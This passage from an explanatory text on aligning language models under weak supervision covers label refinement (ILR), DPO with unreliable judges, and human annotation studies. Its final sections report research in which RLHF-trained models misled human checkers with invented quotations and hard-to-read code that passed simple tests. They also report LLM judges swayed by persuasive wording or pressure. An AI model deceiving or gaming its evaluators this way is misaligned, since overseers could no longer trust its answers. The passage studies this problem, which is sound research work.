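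The experiments covered four combinations of supervisor, student and task. A two-billion-parameter model supervised a seven-billion-parameter model on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K and, separately, on a mixture of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests. It also supervised a 70-billion-parameter model on BIRD, which tests writing database queries in SQL. The seven-billion-parameter model supervised the 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K.

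After SFT, the student outperformed its supervisor in every pairing. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. A likely reason is that the student already has much of the ability it needs and learns the supervisor's correct steps more easily than the supervisor's scattered mistakes. The student still copied some of those mistakes and scored well below the same model trained on correct demonstrations.

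A student model can also outperform its teacher without learning anything from it. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on weaker models' solutions to GSM8K and found that it gained no mathematical ability from them.

Several rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO) with the unreliable judge improved the students little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse, although comparisons should have helped to correct the copied mistakes. When Ye and colleagues replaced the judge on GSM8K with one that always had the correct answer, DPO improved the student, even though the student had started from the same flawed demonstrations.

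The earlier formula for the best model under the KL penalty shows that the problem lies in choosing β, the penalty's strength. Suppose the student has copied a mistake and answers one question correctly only 10% of the time, but answers another correctly 90% of the time. The judge scores the correct answer one point higher on the first question, but scores a wrong answer one point higher on the second.

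| Penalty | First question: chance of a correct answer | Second question: chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 90% |
| Strong (β = 3) | 13% | 87% |
| Weak (β = 0.3) | 76% | 24% |

A weak penalty lets training correct the copied mistake, but it also lets the bad judgement ruin the other answer. A stronger penalty limits that damage but leaves the mistake almost untouched. On GSM8K, weaker penalties worked better with the perfect judge, but with the unreliable judge only a narrow range of fairly strong penalties gave any improvement. Stiennon and colleagues had seen a similar effect with their reward model. Light optimization improved the summaries, but under heavy optimization the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

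### Using comparisons to repair the demonstrations

Ye and colleagues proposed using the judge's comparisons to correct the training data instead of training on them directly. Each round of their method, iterative label refinement (ILR), has six steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the base model on each half.
3. Have each copy answer the prompts in the half it was not trained on. On its own half, it might simply repeat mistakes it had memorized.
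4. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration for that prompt.
5. Replace the demonstration where the judge prefers the new answer, starting with the most confident judgements and changing at most 15% of the dataset.
6. Fine-tune the base model again from scratch on the revised dataset.

A wrong judgement in ILR puts one bad demonstration into the dataset, and the SFT results showed that students can tolerate some bad demonstrations. Each round restarts from the base model, so no penalty keeps the new student close to the old one's mistakes. Recall Rewrite edits demonstrations by questioning the model about individual claims, whereas ILR accepts or rejects whole answers, so it can also replace faulty reasoning.

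Ye and colleagues compared ILR with several versions of DPO on the smaller GSM8K pairing. The table gives the student's accuracy after each round.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO adjusted for errors in the comparisons (cDPO) | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| DPO on comparisons between demonstrations and new answers | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
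| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The third row is the most informative because that version of DPO used the same kind of comparison as ILR and still got worse over time. So ILR's advantage seems to come mainly from how it uses the judgements. The gain is small, though, at about two points between the first round and the best one. ILR also beat DPO in the other three pairings, and on GSM8K it helped the 70-billion-parameter student more than the smaller one.

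The judge was necessary even though it was unreliable. When Ye and colleagues replaced the same share of demonstrations each round without using the judge, performance fell on every task. Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose the demonstration is wrong and the new answer is right for 150 prompts, and the reverse is true for 100. A judge that is right 70% of the time fixes 105 demonstrations and spoils 30, a net gain of 75, while replacing all 250 gains only 50. If the demonstrations improve until each group has 100 prompts, the judge still gains 40, but blind replacement gains nothing. This doesn't explain why blind replacement made the students worse. Ye and colleagues suggest model collapse, a decline that can occur when models train on unfiltered output from other models.

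With a perfect judge, the refined GSM8K demonstrations became about as accurate as a model trained on correct answers, or more accurate. When the demonstrations and comparisons were both reliable, DPO worked well and ILR was unnecessary.

### Hurried people

Ye and colleagues then repeated the test with people. They recruited online workers to answer 1,000 instructions from the Alpaca dataset, gave them one to two minutes for each answer, and told them not to look anything up. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on these demonstrations. Other workers then had between 30 seconds and a minute to make each comparison. ILR and DPO each received 1,000 comparisons per round for two rounds.

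One instruction was to explain the concept of a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. The human demonstrator described a forest in nature that does not appear on maps. The model trained on the other half of the data explained the term correctly, and a worker chose its answer to replace the demonstration. The worker may not have been able to write that explanation, but could tell it was better.

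ILR improved the model in both rounds, as judged by GPT-4o. DPO with a strong penalty improved it slowly, while DPO with a weak penalty improved it quickly at first and then levelled off. In each round, workers were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better than the human one for more than 20% of the questions. They chose the model's answers less often in the second round, so the method may run out of corrections to make. Length may explain some of the improvement, because the hurried workers generally wrote shorter answers than GPT-4, and model judges often favour longer ones.

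Time pressure is an imperfect substitute for tasks that are beyond human ability. A hurried worker can still recognize a good explanation of a random forest, but someone who doesn't understand an advanced proof may not recognize a correct one however long they have. Ye and colleagues note that their human results most resembled the simulations with bad demonstrations and *good* comparisons. They also used only DPO and close variants of it for preference training, so reinforcement learning with a separate reward model might work better when judgements are bad.

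The study also tested only one kind of mismatch. Its demonstrators were less capable than the student or had too little time, whereas the phone company's agent knew more than the model. If a judge who could see the customer's plan applied ILR to the transcripts, they would keep every correct fee, so the refined dataset would be just as misleading as the original.

### Other ways to use weak supervision

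Somerstep and colleagues proved that one kind of label refinement leaves an error that more data cannot remove. In their version, no judge compares answers. A strong model reads examples from a weak one, infers what kind of answer is wanted and writes new labels itself. The new labels then follow the distribution

$$q_{\text{refined}}(y \mid x) = \sum_k p(y \mid x, k)\,\hat q(k \mid x)$$

Here *k* is the kind of answer wanted, *p*(*y* | *x*, *k*) is the probability that the strong model gives answer *y* to prompt *x* given *k*, and *q̂*(*k* | *x*) is the probability that it infers *k* from the weak examples. If the examples are meant to teach metric units but the strong model infers this only 90% of the time, a tenth of its labels will use other units, no matter how many prompts it relabels. ILR's judge could reject those labels, so the proof does not apply directly to ILR.

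Several newer methods use something other than a ranking from the weak supervisor. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model comments on a strong model's answer without having to solve the problem or pick the best answer. The strong model then learns by self-distillation, with the comment replacing a demonstration in the teacher's prompt. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses experts' written comments to update a reward model, and reports that reward models trained only on the experts' numerical scores were much less robust.

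*DE-Venus* (2026) is closer to ILR because it keeps, reweights or replaces weak labels during training. One method it supports, TraPO, starts with a small set of verified examples and tracks how often the model's answers to each question match its majority answer as training proceeds. It excludes unlabelled questions whose pattern of agreement differs from that of the verified examples.

### Judges who approve wrong answers

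Comparisons become less reliable if training teaches a model to persuade its judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people check a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to test it.

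RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 points but barely changed how often the model was right. The share of wrong answers that people approved also rose. On the story questions, it went from 41% to 65% with a reward model made for the task, and from 47% to 70% with a general one. On programming, it went from 30% to 48%. The models had learned to invent convincing quotations and to write programs that were hard to read but passed the simple tests people tried.

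These numbers are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they seem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the original study's code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The model being trained had to guess on those questions. The reward models did not receive the story at all, so the reward could depend only on how plausible the model's argument sounded.

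Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the general reward model, the full stories and a newer Llama model, and RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but reintroduced the errors that left out story text, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from supplying the full stories. They did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment, and they accept that training on human approval can reward deception. Wen and colleagues showed that people often approve wrong answers under time pressure, but their set-up probably exaggerated how much RLHF adds to the problem.

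People may not hold firm preferences between answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online participants to choose between two AI responses and then explain their choice. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly replaced the chosen response with the rejected one. Participants did not notice 91% of these swaps. One participant chose a response explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected response, which described Lucifer as a planet.

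Failing to notice a swap does not prove that the original choice was wrong, and ordinary annotation doesn't involve swaps. Participants also agreed with the existing labels for the same data only 56% of the time, barely better than chance, which is a more direct sign that comparisons can be unreliable. On a different task, Stiennon and colleagues' trained labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time.

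Wu also trained reward models on comparisons with some of the labels deliberately reversed. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in a small model, and reversing about 33% halved it in a larger one. The usual measure, how often the reward model ranks a pair correctly, was barely affected at first. With 10% of the labels reversed, the small model's accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Errors did far more harm in pairs whose answers were hardest to tell apart, which are presumably also the ones people most often get wrong.

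Using language models as judges does not avoid the problem. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), all 14 models tested often gave higher scores to incorrect mathematics solutions when they contained persuasive language. When Wu correctly reported the choice a model had made and pressed it to change that choice, it gave in about 91% of the time in the median case, although most of the models he tested corrected him when he calmly misreported their choice.
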